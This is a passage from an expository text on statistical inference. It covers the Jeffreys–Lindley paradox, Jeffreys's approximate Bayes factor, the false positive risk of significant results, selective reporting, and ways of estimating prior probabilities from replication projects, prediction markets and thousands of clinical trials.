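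Bartlett suggested avoiding the paradox by narrowing the prior as the sample grows, since people who run large studies usually expect small effects. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) reaches a related result, removing the paradox with priors that are completely indifferent to sample size. *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* objects that if the prior always narrows in step with the standard error, no amount of data can provide strong evidence for the null hypothesis. Researchers also collect large samples for reasons unrelated to the effect they expect, such as generous funding or a cheap online survey.

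Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the conflict to the exact null hypothesis, which stands in for a small range of acceptable values. In a large enough study, an effect can be statistically significant but too small to matter. This describes many real cases, but replacing the exact null hypothesis with a range does not remove the conflict. Suppose the sceptic's hypothesis is a narrow normal curve around zero, with a tenth of the variance of the alternative's prior. As the sample grows at a fixed p value, the Bayes factor for the sceptic's hypothesis approaches √10, or about 3.2, instead of growing without limit, so the data still favour that hypothesis.

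The frequentist Aris Spanos sees nothing paradoxical in a small p value from a very large study, because such a study can detect trivial effects. In one of his examples, p is .0027 and a Bayes factor favours the null hypothesis by 8 to 1. Spanos thinks the Bayes factor is misleading here, and recommends calculating how large a departure from the null hypothesis the data warrant. Robert replies in his paper that researchers would then have to choose another threshold and decide which departures matter. That is true, but choosing the width of a prior requires a similar judgement.

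*Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) likewise treats the paradox as a sign that someone has applied the Bayesian method outside the conditions in which it is useful. But the conflict can also arise between two Bayesian answers. *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* compares data sets of 20, 82 and 332 observations. All three favour a positive effect over a negative one by 48 to 1, but the Bayes factor for an effect over no effect falls from 2 to 1 to 1/2 as the sample size increases. The p value tracks the evidence about the effect's direction, so it does not reflect this change in the evidence about whether there is an effect at all.

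These explanations are largely compatible. A reader needs both the p value and the sample size to judge whether an effect exists, but how much the sample size matters depends on which effects the alternative hypothesis predicts.

### Jeffreys's approximate Bayes factor

Jeffreys usually stated his Bayes factors in favour of the null hypothesis, and most had the same approximate form. With a unit-information prior, it is

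Bayes factor for the null hypothesis ≈ √n × exp(−z²/2).

Readers can calculate z from a two-sided p value, so they need only p and n for the formula. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers simplified it further in a 2022 paper, which Bayesian Spectacles introduced in *From p-values to Bayes Factors with 3p√n*. When p is .10 or less, exp(−z²/2) is roughly 3p, so the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is about 3p√n.

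For a study with 100 observations and p = .05, the rule gives 3 × .05 × 10 = 1.5, so the data slightly favour the null hypothesis. If p = .005, it gives 0.15, so the data favour an effect by 1/0.15, or 6.7 to 1. The rule is very accurate near p = .05 but increasingly overstates the evidence for an effect as p gets smaller. For p = .005, the exact Bayes factor with this prior is about 4.9 instead of 6.7. If the null hypothesis had a probability of 1/2 before the study, its probability afterwards is 17%, not the 13% the rule gives.

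The n in these formulas is the effective sample size, which can differ from the number of people in the study. For paired data, it is the number of pairs. For two separate groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, Aust and colleagues give it as n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), so two groups of 100 have an effective sample size of 50. Using 200 instead would double the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis. A study that compares 10 patients with 1,000 has an effective sample size of only 9.9.

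### How accurate is the approximation?

Aust and colleagues compared Jeffreys's approximation with standard Bayes factors for 704 published t tests, using the same wide prior for both. The two differed by more than a factor of 3 only in very small samples, where the approximation tended to understate strong evidence for an effect. They also analysed 39 published comparisons of two proportions, each in two ways. The approximation again stayed close to the full calculation, but the one-sided p value had no clear relationship to it.

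An error of a factor of 3 can matter to a reader who wants a probability, because it can change 50% to 75%, though Jeffreys thought it would seldom matter. The comparisons test only the shortcut, not the prior, so they show that a reader who accepts a wide prior can usually skip the full calculation.

An exact Bayes factor averages the alternative hypothesis's predictions over every effect that the prior allows. Jeffreys's approximation replaces this average with the height of the prior at the observed estimate. Aust and colleagues list five conditions for this to work:

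- The model's other unknown quantities must either be unrelated to the effect, in a technical sense, or have vague priors.
- The estimate must follow a normal curve, at least approximately.
- The prior must be a smooth, proper distribution that does not rule out the observed estimate.
- The standard error must be small compared with the width of the prior, or the prior must be nearly flat around the estimate.
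- Nobody may have adjusted the p value for multiple comparisons, since z could not then be recovered correctly.

The fourth condition fails when the researcher expects very small effects. Suppose the district's prior for the reading app had a standard deviation of only half a standard error. The observed estimate would lie far out in the prior's tail, where the prior's height is almost zero, so Jeffreys's approximation would favour the null hypothesis by about 159 to 1, although the exact Bayes factor would favour an effect by 1.3 to 1.

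Even with a unit-information prior, results in small samples depend on where the prior is centred. The 3p√n rule centres it on the estimate, which uses the data twice and overstates the evidence for an effect, by a factor of about 1.5 with 10 observations and p = .005. The R Project's manual page *p to bf* describes software that converts p values this way, but warns people to use it at their own risk and recommends a more accurate function that starts from the fitted model.

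### Significant results that favour the null hypothesis

In *Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor*, Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues (2025) extended the approximation to tests of several effects at once and applied it to 71,126 results from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Of the 30,790 results with p values of .05 or less, 4,088 (about 13%) favoured the null hypothesis. They counted 487 instances of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox and estimated that 35.5% of the significant results provided at most "anecdotal" evidence for an effect (a Bayes factor of 3 or less).

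Velidi and colleagues call the 4,088 results candidate false positives, but probably not all of them are false. They found that the share of all results that were significant at a given level but favoured the null hypothesis was close to the level itself, as one might expect if these results were false positives. However, if the registry's p values are valid and researchers did not selectively report significant results, true null hypotheses should give non-significant results 95% of the time. Only 40,336 results were non-significant, so there would be at most about 42,500 true null hypotheses, which would produce about 2,100 false positives. At least about 2,000 of the 4,088 effects would then be real, even though the Bayes factor favoured the null hypothesis.

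Some textbooks label ranges of p values, for example "strong" for values between .001 and .01. Bayesians use similar scales, calling a Bayes factor between 3 and 10 moderate evidence and one above 10 strong. Aust and colleagues found that, with a unit-information prior, the two scales agree only at an effective sample size of about 8. At that size, p = .005 gives a Bayes factor of 11 for an effect. At 80, the same p value gives 5.5, which is moderate. A p value of .01 is moderate evidence for an effect at 50 observations and evidence of the same strength against one at 10,000. The agreement at 8 is a best case, because the Bayes factor there is close to the largest that any normal prior centred on zero allows.

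The verbal scales for p values have no category for evidence in favour of the null hypothesis, and a large p value in a small study provides little such evidence. With a unit-information prior, the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis cannot exceed about √n, so a study needs at least 9 observations to provide moderate evidence of no effect and about 100 for strong evidence. A non-significant result can be informative in a larger sample. With 100 observations, p = .30 favours the null hypothesis by about 6 to 1, but p = .10 does so by only 2.6 to 1.

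Such evidence for the null hypothesis depends heavily on the width of the prior. If the reading app's 784 pairs had given p = .50, the result would favour no effect by 22 to 1 under the unit-information prior. Under the district's own prior, in which effects of about 0.1 are typical, it would favour no effect by only 2.4 to 1, because an app with a small benefit could easily have produced the same result.

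## How often is a significant result a false positive?

A test at the .05 level gives a significant result for 5% of true null hypotheses. The share of significant results that are false positives differs from this 5% because it also depends on how many of the tested effects are real. If half of them are real and the tests have 80% power, about 6% of significant results are false positives. If only one in ten is real, 36% are. Among results with p values just below .05, roughly 26% are false positives in the first case and 76% in the second.

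### Testing as screening

Colquhoun (2014) explains these figures in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* by comparing significance tests with medical screening. One screening test for mild cognitive impairment detects about 80% of the people who have the condition and clears about 95% of those who don't. About 1% of the population has it. If 10,000 people take the test, it detects 80 of the 100 who are impaired, but it also gives a positive result to 495 of the 9,900 who are not. Of the 575 people who test positive, 86% therefore do not have the condition.

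In a significance test, α corresponds to the rate of false alarms, power to the rate of detection, and the prior probability of a real effect to how common the condition is. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. With 80% power, 80 of the working drugs give significant results. At the .05 level, so do 45 of the 900 useless ones. That makes 125 significant results, and 45 of them, or 36%, are false positives. This share is the false positive risk. If π is the prior probability of a real effect, then

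false positive risk = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π].

The same rule is simpler when stated in odds. The odds of a real effect after a significant result are the odds beforehand multiplied by power/α (Pauker, 2005, *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*). This ratio is the Bayes factor for someone who knows only that the result was significant. With 80% power and α = .05, it is 16.

| Power | Half of tested effects are real | One in ten is real | One in a hundred is real |
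|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 36% | 86% |
| 50% | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 20% | 20% | 69% | 96% |

At a 5% significance level, the share of significant results that are false positives can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of the tested effects are real. Every significant result is a false positive if the researcher tests only homeopathic pills that are identical to the placebo, and none is if every tested effect is real.

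### Results near .05 and results below .05

The table combines all significant results, including those with p values far below .05. A reader whose study gave p = .047 needs to know how often results with p values near .047 are false positives.

Colquhoun simulated 100,000 experiments in which a treatment did nothing and 100,000 in which it raised the average by one standard deviation. Each experiment used a t test to compare two groups of 16 people, which gave 78% power to detect the real effect. The p value fell between .045 and .05 in 511 experiments with useless treatments and 1,424 with effective ones. If half of all tested treatments work, 511 of these 1,935 results, or 26%, are false positives. If only one in ten works, there are nine useless treatments for every effective one, and 76% of such results are false positives.

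Results in this range made up about 10% of all the significant results from useless treatments, but less than 2% of those from effective treatments, which usually gave much smaller p values.

*The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2017) replaced the simulation with an exact calculation. For two groups of 16, a two-sided p value of .05 means that the test statistic t is either 2.04 or −2.04. If the treatment does nothing, the probability density of t is 0.0526 at each of these values, or about 0.105 in total. If the treatment adds one standard deviation, t is usually near 2.8, and its density is 0.290 at 2.04 and practically zero at −2.04. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.290/0.105, or 2.76. If the prior probability of a real effect is .5, the false positive risk is 1/(1 + 2.76), or 27%. If the prior is .1, the risk is 77%. The simulation gave slightly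 lower figures because it included p values a little below .05.

Adding the two heights is right for a reader who knows only the two-sided p value or who thought benefit and harm equally probable. A researcher who had predicted a benefit and then observed one would divide by 0.0526 alone. This would give a Bayes factor of 5.5 and a false positive risk of 15% or 62%, depending on which of the two priors the researcher held.

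For smaller p values, Colquhoun's calculation gives the following results:

| Exact p value | Bayes factor for a real effect | False positive risk, prior probability .5 | False positive risk, prior probability .1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 2.8 | 27% | 77% |
| .025 | 6.1 | 14% | 60% |
| .01 | 15 | 6% | 37% |
| .005 | 29 | 3% | 24% |
| .001 | 100 | 1% | 8% |

Power has little effect on the risk of a false positive at p = .05 in studies of this kind. With a prior probability of 1/2, the risk is 25% with 4 people per group, 21% with 8 and 27% with 16, although power rises from 22% to 78%. At p = .001, sample size matters more, and the risk falls from 11% to 1% over the same range.

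Both ways of counting are correct. With a prior probability of 1/2, 6% is the average over all significant results, some of which have a risk near 27% and many of which have a risk below 1%. The average is useful to a journal that wants to know how many false positives will pass its threshold, or to a company that plans to develop every drug that passes a test. It is also the best estimate a reader can make if a paper reports only "p < .05". But a reader who knows the exact p value should use it. If p = .047, the average is too low because it includes much stronger results that the study could have produced but didn't.

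This distinction affects the proposal to lower the significance threshold to .005. According to Colquhoun, its supporters calculated that the new threshold would reduce the false positive risk to about 5% when one tested effect in ten is real. That figure is the average for all results below .005, and the risk for a result of exactly .005 is 24%.

### A model of whole research fields

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) applied the screening model to medical research and added a term for bias, u. This is the proportion of otherwise nonsignificant analyses that researchers report as significant because of poor design, flexible analysis or selective reporting. Bias raises the probability of a significant report from α to α + u(1 − α) when there is no effect, and from power to power + u(1 − power) when there is one.

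Even a little bias greatly weakens the evidence from a significant result. With u = 10%, the false positive rate among true null hypotheses rises from 5% to 14.5%, while the detection rate rises only from 80% to 82%, so the Bayes factor for a significant result falls from 16 to 5.7.

The next table uses Ioannidis's assumptions for several types of study. (A meta-analysis combines the results of earlier studies.)

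| Type of study | Prior probability of a real effect | Power | Bias | False positive risk without bias | False positive risk with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, well-run randomized trial | 50% | 80% | 10% | 6% | 15% |
| Meta-analysis of good trials | 67% | 95% | 30% | 3% | 15% |
| Meta-analysis of small, inconclusive studies | 25% | 80% | 40% | 16% | 59% |
| Small but well-run early trial | 17% | 20% | 20% | 56% | 77% |
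| Large exploratory study of disease risks | 9% | 80% | 30% | 38% | 80% |
| Small exploratory study of disease risks | 9% | 20% | 30% | 71% | 88% |

Most types of study have a false positive risk above 50%, and Ioannidis concluded that "it can be proven that most claimed research findings are false."

Goodman and Greenland (2007) reject this proof in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, though they agree that false findings are more common than many people suspect. They first object that the model treats p = .0001 and p = .04 as equally strong evidence because both are significant. At 80% power, this limits the Bayes factor to 16. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1%, learning only that p is .05 or less raises that probability to 14%, whereas learning that p is exactly .001 raises it to 50%.

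Goodman and Greenland's second objection concerns the bias term, which limits how strong the evidence can be even if researchers adopt a far stricter threshold. With 95% power and 30% bias, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 3.2, however small α is. They point out that the only studies in the model whose findings are probably true are those that Ioannidis had given a prior probability of at least 50%, so his conclusion comes mostly from his assumptions.

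In a reply, Ioannidis (2007) argues that modest p values are the norm. Almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p values between .01 and .05. He also defends the limit that bias places on the evidence. Even if a test always detected real effects and never produced a false positive by chance, a finding would be more likely to be true than false only if bias (u) was smaller than the prior odds of a real effect. In a field where those odds are 1 to 10, bias would have to be below 10%. Ioannidis adds that the rates at which later studies have refuted earlier ones agree with the estimates that include bias.

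Whether the limit is realistic depends on the kind of bias. A badly designed comparison can produce a p value of any size, so a tiny p value does not rule out this kind of bias. A researcher who tries a few extra analyses will often get from .15 to .04, but hardly ever to .0001. The model treats both kinds of bias the same way, so it is too pessimistic about very small p values in fields where extra analyses are the main problem. It shows that most findings would be false under assumptions that are quite plausible for exploratory research, but it does not prove that most are false, since nobody has measured u or the prior odds well enough.

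Another criticism is that the model allows effects to be only exactly zero or one fixed size. In *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022) simulated fields in which effects can have any size, and counted a finding as true only if the effect was at least half a standard deviation and in the reported direction. When effects followed a normal curve centred on zero, the false positive risk for a large, well-run trial was 24%, compared with 15% in the two-size model. For a large exploratory study it was 83%, compared with 80%. The increase comes from real effects just below the cut-off, which a powerful study will often detect. It is debatable whether such findings should be called false, but the model's conclusions do not depend on allowing only two effect sizes.

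### Is one hypothesis a draw from a pool?

In *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, Mayo and Morey (2017) argue that the share of true null hypotheses in a field is irrelevant to evaluating a test, and that calculating false positive rates from it distracts from the evidence. Spanos (2010) makes the related argument that frequentist tests do not assign probabilities to hypotheses, so critics mislead when they use medical screening to argue that frequentist testing commits the base-rate fallacy. In a set of slides, Mayo (2019) calls the screening calculation "Fine for Luggage". An airport can count how many suitcases contain something dangerous, but a scientific hypothesis does not come from a batch of thousands of similar ones.

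Colquhoun replies that the prior probability of a hypothesis is sometimes an ordinary frequency that someone could in principle measure. If a scientist spends a lifetime testing drugs one at a time, and some fraction of those drugs work, then picking one to test is like drawing a ball from an urn, and the prior probability that it works is that fraction. Colquhoun accepts that this does not apply to every hypothesis. The hypothesis that the planets orbit the sun has no such frequency, because there is no collection of solar systems in which it is true of some and false of others.

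The reply is convincing for drug candidates or genes, which researchers test in large numbers. For the school district's reading app, the pool is harder to choose. The app belongs to the pool of all reading apps, but also to the smaller pools of apps that teachers designed and apps that did well in a pilot study, and the share of apps that work may differ between pools. The district must decide which pool is most relevant, and it may know things about this app that no pool reflects, so the app's prior probability is partly a judgement. The objection therefore shows that a false positive risk is not a property of the test, but the district still needs a prior if it wants to know how probable it is that the app works.

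### How much depends on the assumed effect?

Colquhoun's figures of 26% and 76% come from a single assumed effect of one standard deviation. Colquhoun defends this choice by arguing that any other effect size gives the same results if the sample size is adjusted to keep power the same. An experiment also has only one true effect, so Colquhoun thinks it makes no sense to draw a new one from a prior distribution for every simulated repetition.

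This defence does not help a reader who doesn't know the true effect, and who therefore doesn't know the power either. The psychologist Samantha Anderson, in *Misinterpreting p* (2019), ran simulations that show how much this can matter. They compared two groups of 20 or 60 people and used five different true effects. With 60 people per group and a prior probability of 1/2, a p value between .045 and .05 gave the following probabilities that the null hypothesis was true:

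| Assumed true effect, in standard deviations | Probability of the null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.7 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 96% |

The probability is so high for the largest effect because, if the effect were that large, a study of this size would almost always produce a much smaller p value. Across both sample sizes and all five effects, the lowest probability was 20%. With a different assumed effect, the probability can therefore be much higher than Colquhoun's 26% but not much lower, which agrees with the Bayes factor bounds for symmetric priors.

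The risk of a false positive can be higher or lower than 26%, depending on the prior probability of a real effect. Colquhoun calls the risk at a prior probability of .5 a minimum, arguing that nobody should assume a higher value without hard evidence because that would amount to knowing the answer before the experiment. But a prior probability of .6 is far from certainty, and it may well be reasonable for a large trial that follows several promising smaller ones. Ioannidis gave confirmatory meta-analyses a prior probability of 67%. The 26% is therefore a minimum only for readers who had no particular reason to expect an effect.

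Some researchers have tried to estimate the share of false findings from published p values instead of assuming it. Leek (2013) defends one such attempt in *Why I disagree with Andrew Gelman's critique of my paper*. The paper he defends, written with Leah Jager, was originally titled "Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true" and put the rate of false positives in leading medical journals at about 14%. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the published p values, which researchers may have selected.

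### Searching for a small p value

All the calculations so far compare how often a particular p value occurs when the effect is real and when it is absent. They assume that the researcher ran one test and would have reported any result. If the researcher ran several tests and reported only the lowest p value, both frequencies change.

In the extreme case, a researcher has so many ways to analyse the data that one of them always gives p < .05. The researcher will then report a significant result whether or not there is an effect. The Bayes factor for that result is 1, so it should not change how probable a reader thinks the effect is.

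Less extensive searches for a significant result weaken the evidence but leave some. Patra and Jha found a 37.6% false positive rate for 100 looks at the data. At that rate, the Bayes factor for "significant at some point" would be at most 1/.376, or 2.7, even if the researcher never missed a real effect, compared with 16 for a single test with 80% power. A researcher who measures three unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment has a 14% probability of at least one significant result, and one who measures five has a 23% probability.

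Anderson repeated the simulations with three and five outcomes. The outcomes had a correlation of .3 with one another, and the treatment affected either all of them equally or none of them. The simulated researcher tested each outcome separately and reported the smallest p value. For reported values between .045 and .05, the lowest probabilities of the null hypothesis for any effect and sample size were as follows:

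| Prior probability of the null hypothesis | One outcome | Three outcomes | Five outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| 80% | 50% | 70% | 75% |

These are the best cases. The null hypothesis is more likely to be true when a researcher tests several outcomes and picks the smallest p value. If that p value is .048, each group has 60 people, and the treatment is equally likely to have no effect or an effect of half a standard deviation, the probability of the null hypothesis is 28% with one outcome, 73% with three and 90% with five. Testing more outcomes makes a smallest p value just below .05 more common when the treatment does nothing but rarer when it works, because the smallest of several p values is then usually much lower. A smallest p value of .048 among five outcomes is therefore evidence against an effect of this size.

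The numbers would be different if the treatment affected only one of the outcomes, or if the researcher stopped at the first significant result. But the practice is common. Anderson cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 63% admitted that they had not reported all of a study's outcomes.

Colquhoun notes that correcting p values for the number of tests controls only how often a true null hypothesis gives a significant result, so the false positive risk remains higher than the corrected p value.

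Some unreported tests do more harm than others. Goodman and Greenland imagine a trial of a heart drug in which p is .20 for deaths and .001 for heart function. If the researchers report only heart function, they do not misstate the evidence about it, although they may mislead readers who assume that the drug also saves lives. Manipulating the data on deaths until p is .01 would be much worse. Anderson's simulations do not apply to reporting only heart function, because they treat all the outcomes as measures of one hypothesis. If each outcome is a separate question, the reader can judge it by its own prior probability. When researchers search through thousands of genes, the prior probability for each gene is very low, and Goodman and Greenland warn that adding a penalty for bias may penalize the same search twice.

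Selection can also happen between research teams. Ioannidis claimed that findings are less likely to be true in "hot" fields, where many teams study the same question. If ten teams test an effect that does not exist, the probability that at least one of them gets a significant result is 40%. If the effect is real and each team has 80% power, at least one success is practically certain. The Bayes factor for "at least one team found something" is therefore only about 2.5. Goodman and Greenland object that a single significant study provides the same evidence however many other teams there are. They are right about a study that a reader chooses without regard to its result. But if readers hear about a study only because it succeeded, and the other nine teams do not report their results, 2.5 is closer to the strength of the evidence they have. Ioannidis defends the claim for this situation, and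 agrees that many teams make a field more reliable if they share all their results.

Replication can greatly reduce the risk of a false positive, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argue in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. If one tested effect in ten is real, a single significant result at 80% power has a false positive risk of 36%. If a second, independent study of the same size is also significant, the combined Bayes factor is 16 × 16, or 256, and the risk falls to 3%. This assumes that neither study is biased and that nobody has hidden a failed attempt. In practice, replications have often failed. The same paper cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

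### Small p values from flawed studies

Even a researcher who runs one planned test and reports it honestly can get a misleading p value if the statistical model is wrong. In the reading-app study, the district assumed that one pair's result does not affect another's. Suppose the 784 pairs come from 28 schools, with 28 pairs in each, and all the app users in a school work in one room with the same supervisor. A good or bad supervisor will shift all their scores together. If this produces a correlation of just .05 between the pairs in a school, the true standard error is about 1.5 times the one the district calculated.

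With this mistake, a useless app would give p < .05 in about 20% of studies instead of 5%. If half of all such apps work, the false positive risk for a significant result would be about 22% instead of 6%, and if one in ten works, it would be about 72% instead of 36%. The correct p value for the district's result would be .20, not .05. Mayo lists violated assumptions, along with selective reporting and publication bias, among the reasons to doubt a study's reported error probabilities.

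A flawed design can be worse than a flawed model, because a larger sample does not help. Suppose the district lets families choose whether to use the app, and the children of families who choose it would have scored 0.05 standard deviations higher anyway. With 784 pairs, this difference is 1.4 standard errors, so it will sometimes produce a significant result. With 78,400 pairs, it is 14 standard errors, and the p value will be almost zero. Rejecting the null hypothesis that the two groups have the same average is then correct, but the app has done nothing. Colquhoun even calls significance tests invalid for any study that did not assign treatments at random.

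Ioannidis imagines a field in which no nutrient affects the risk of a certain tumour, but published studies link 60 nutrients to it, each with an increase in risk of 20% to 40%. The reported effects would measure only the bias in the studies. The nutrients with the largest reported effects and smallest p values would be those with the most biased studies.

The possibility of such a flaw limits how strong the evidence from any p value can be. Suppose the district thinks there is a 5% chance that its study has a flaw that would make a useless app look as good as a working one. A result in the app's favour is then at most about 20 times as likely if the app works as if it doesn't. If one app in ten works, there is still about a 31% chance that this one does nothing, even if p is one in a billion.

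## Where can the prior probability come from?

With Colquhoun's Bayes factor of 2.76 for p = .05, the null hypothesis has a 27% probability of being true if the prior probability of a real effect was 50%, and a 77% probability if the prior was 10%. Researchers cannot tell from the study's own data which prior is right. They have based priors on a convention, on how often similar hypotheses have proved true, on the results of earlier trials and on expert opinion. They can also calculate the prior that a conclusion requires and ask whether anyone could reasonably believe it.

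### The even split

Harold Jeffreys gave the null hypothesis and the alternative a probability of 1/2 each when there was no reason to favour either. Berger and Sellke did the same, because rejecting a hypothesis that already looked improbable would not impress anyone. An even split also simplifies the arithmetic, because the prior odds are 1 and so the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor.

Colquhoun (2018), in *The False Positive Risk*, treats 1/2 as the highest prior probability that a researcher may assume without hard data, not as a neutral starting point. Where most ideas fail, as in early drug testing, a prior of 1/2 overstates the chance that a drug works.

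The main weakness of the convention is that it depends on how someone divides the possibilities. The school district split its prior evenly between "the reading app does nothing" and "the app has some effect", and the probability that the app does nothing was 35% after the study. The district could as easily have put a third of the prior on each of three possibilities, that the app helps, does nothing or harms. With the same normal curve for the size of any effect, the probability that the app does nothing would then have been 21% after the study.

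Assigning a prior probability of 50% to each of many hypotheses can also have absurd consequences. A district that gives each of ten unrelated apps a 50% chance of working must be 99.9% sure that at least one works.

### Track records

If a researcher knows what share of similar hypotheses turned out to be true, that share is an obvious prior. In *Sifting the evidence*, Sterne and Davey Smith (2001) assumed that 10% of the hypotheses tested in medical research are true. By 1985 epidemiologists had identified nearly 300 risk factors for coronary heart disease, and it seemed unlikely that more than a small fraction of them really raised the risk.

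The 10% is an informed guess, since nobody had gone through the 300 risk factors and counted the real ones. Sterne and Davey Smith wrote that the true share is impossible to know, and used the figure only for illustration. Sellke, who cites their figure, lists some obstacles to a proper estimate. Publication bias is hard to model, fields change over time, and some hypotheses never get a definite answer. Researchers may also drop ideas after disappointing pilot data, which changes the share of true hypotheses among those that reach a full study.

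Large replication projects provide better data. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology repeated studies from three leading psychology journals. According to *Predicting replicability*, a pooled analysis of forecasting studies, 36% of the findings replicated. Converting this rate to a prior takes two steps.

The first step is to estimate what share of the original findings were real. A replication of a real effect succeeds as often as its power allows. A replication of a false positive gives a significant result in the original direction only 2.5% of the time. If S is the share of real effects, then

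replication rate = power × S + 2.5% × (1 − S).

With a replication rate of 36% and a power of 75%, S is 46%. The second step is to remove the evidence that the original studies provided. A significant result at 75% power has a Bayes factor of .75/.05, or 15, so we divide the odds of a real effect by 15, which gives a prior probability of about 5%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed power. If power was 45% in both the original studies and the replications, then 79% of the original findings were real, and the prior was 29%. The replication rate of 36% fits both sets of assumptions equally well.

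Statisticians who have modelled the project's results disagree in much the same way. One model allows for unpublished nonsignificant results and estimates that the published findings came from about 700 tests, about 93% of them of negligible effects. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* used a simpler model and concluded that a substantial majority of the project's findings were true positives. These conclusions are closer than they look, because the 93% refers to all the tests, published or not, and even on that model about half of the significant results were real. The simpler model also counts any effect in the reported direction as real, however small.

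The newest large project had a higher success rate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 positive claims (55%) replicated. The claims came from papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the effect sizes in the original papers. If that was their real power, about 54% of the claims were true, and if the original studies had 80% power, the prior would be about 7%. But published effect sizes tend to be too large, so the real power was probably lower and the share of true claims higher. The estimate also depends on what counts as success, because the paper's thirteen measures gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

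Even an accurate base rate is an average over a whole field. A reader who knows nothing else about a hypothesis can use it as the prior, but most readers know something more and have to decide how far to adjust it.

### Betting on replications

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, estimated a separate prior for each of 44 studies in the psychology project. In 2012 and again in 2014, they gave a few dozen researchers $100 each to trade contracts on studies whose replications were still under way. A contract paid $1 if the study replicated and nothing otherwise. A price of 55 cents therefore suggests that the traders collectively thought the study had about a 55% chance of replicating.

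The same two steps turn a price into a prior. Suppose the price is 55 cents and the replication has 90% power. The traders then put the probability that the finding is real at 60%, or odds of 1.5. If the original study had 80% power, its significant result had a Bayes factor of 16. Dividing 1.5 by 16 gives prior odds of 0.094, or a probability of about 9%.

Dreber and colleagues did this for every study and obtained priors between 0.7% and 66%, with a median of 8.8%. The median probability that the hypothesis was true rose to 56% after the original significant result. After the replications, it was 98% for the findings that replicated and 6% for those that did not. They suggest that the priors were low because top psychology journals favor surprising findings.

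The median is close to the 10% that Sterne and Davey Smith assumed, but it does not directly measure what anyone believed before the original studies. The traders had seen the published results, and the calculation assumes that each significant result came from a single, honestly reported test. If 10% of nonsignificant analyses are reported as significant, the Bayes factor is 5.7 instead of 16, as in Ioannidis's model. The same price of 55 cents then implies a prior of 21%.

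The traders were also too optimistic. Their average price was 55 cents, but only 16 of the 41 completed replications (39%) succeeded. If we use 39% in place of the price in the example above, the prior drops from 9% to 4%. The prices were better at separating strong findings from weak ones than at estimating the overall success rate. If we count a price above 50 cents as a prediction of success, the market predicted 29 of the 41 results (71%) correctly. Predicting that every study would fail would have been correct 61% of the time.

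A more basic objection is that an effect is seldom simply present or absent. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog with the same title as the paper, the writer finds the idea interesting but dislikes calling the hypotheses "true" or "false". A prior of 9% for "true" has no clear meaning for someone who thinks that nearly every effect differs a little from zero. That person needs a prior for the size of the effect.

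### Effect sizes in 23,551 trials

In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (2023), van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues estimated a prior of this kind from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a very large collection of evidence on medical treatments. They expressed the main result of each of 23,551 randomized trials as a z value.

A trial's z value is the sum of the true effect, measured in standard errors, and random error with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody can observe the true effect in a single trial, but researchers can work out the spread of true effects over thousands of trials, because random error adds 1 to the variance of z.

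The researchers described the observed z values with a mixture of four normal curves, all centred on zero. One curve covers 30% of the trials and has a standard deviation of 2.38, which is a variance of 5.66. Subtracting 1 leaves 4.66, so the true effects in this group have a standard deviation of 2.16 standard errors. Doing the same for the other three curves gives a prior for the true effect in a typical trial.

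They then simulated a million trials with true effects from this prior, and gave each trial a replication of the same size. Sorting the trials by p value gave these results:

| Two-sided p value | Estimate has the right sign | Median ratio of estimated to true effect | Replication is significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 to .10 | 91% | 1.74 | 26% |
| .01 to .05 | 95% | 1.56 | 37% |
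| .005 to .01 | 98% | 1.41 | 48% |
| .001 to .005 | 99% | 1.35 | 58% |
| Below .001 | over 99% | 1.16 | 86% |

A p value between .01 and .05 is therefore good evidence about the direction of an effect but poor evidence about its size. Half the estimates in this range are at least 56% too large. The last column also approximates the average power of the trials in each row, because a replication of the same size has the same power as the original.

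For a p value of exactly .05, we can apply the earlier formula for a normal prior to each of the four curves and average the results. This gives a probability of about 7% that the true effect has the opposite sign from the estimate, compared with 2.5% under a flat prior. The probability of a successful replication is about 29%.

Researchers usually plan trials to have 80% or 90% power for the effect they hope to find. Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that the median power for the true effect was only 13%, and that 12% of the trials reached 80%. With power this low, a failed replication is weak evidence that the original finding was a fluke. Even after a p value between .001 and .005, a replication of the same size has a 42% chance of failing, although the original estimate almost certainly has the right sign.

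*Understanding p-values* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, presents this averaging over an estimated population of effects as a second valid way to interpret a p value. An earlier post, *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), makes a bolder claim in its title, that it is "kind of irresponsible now" to ignore the thousands of earlier trials.

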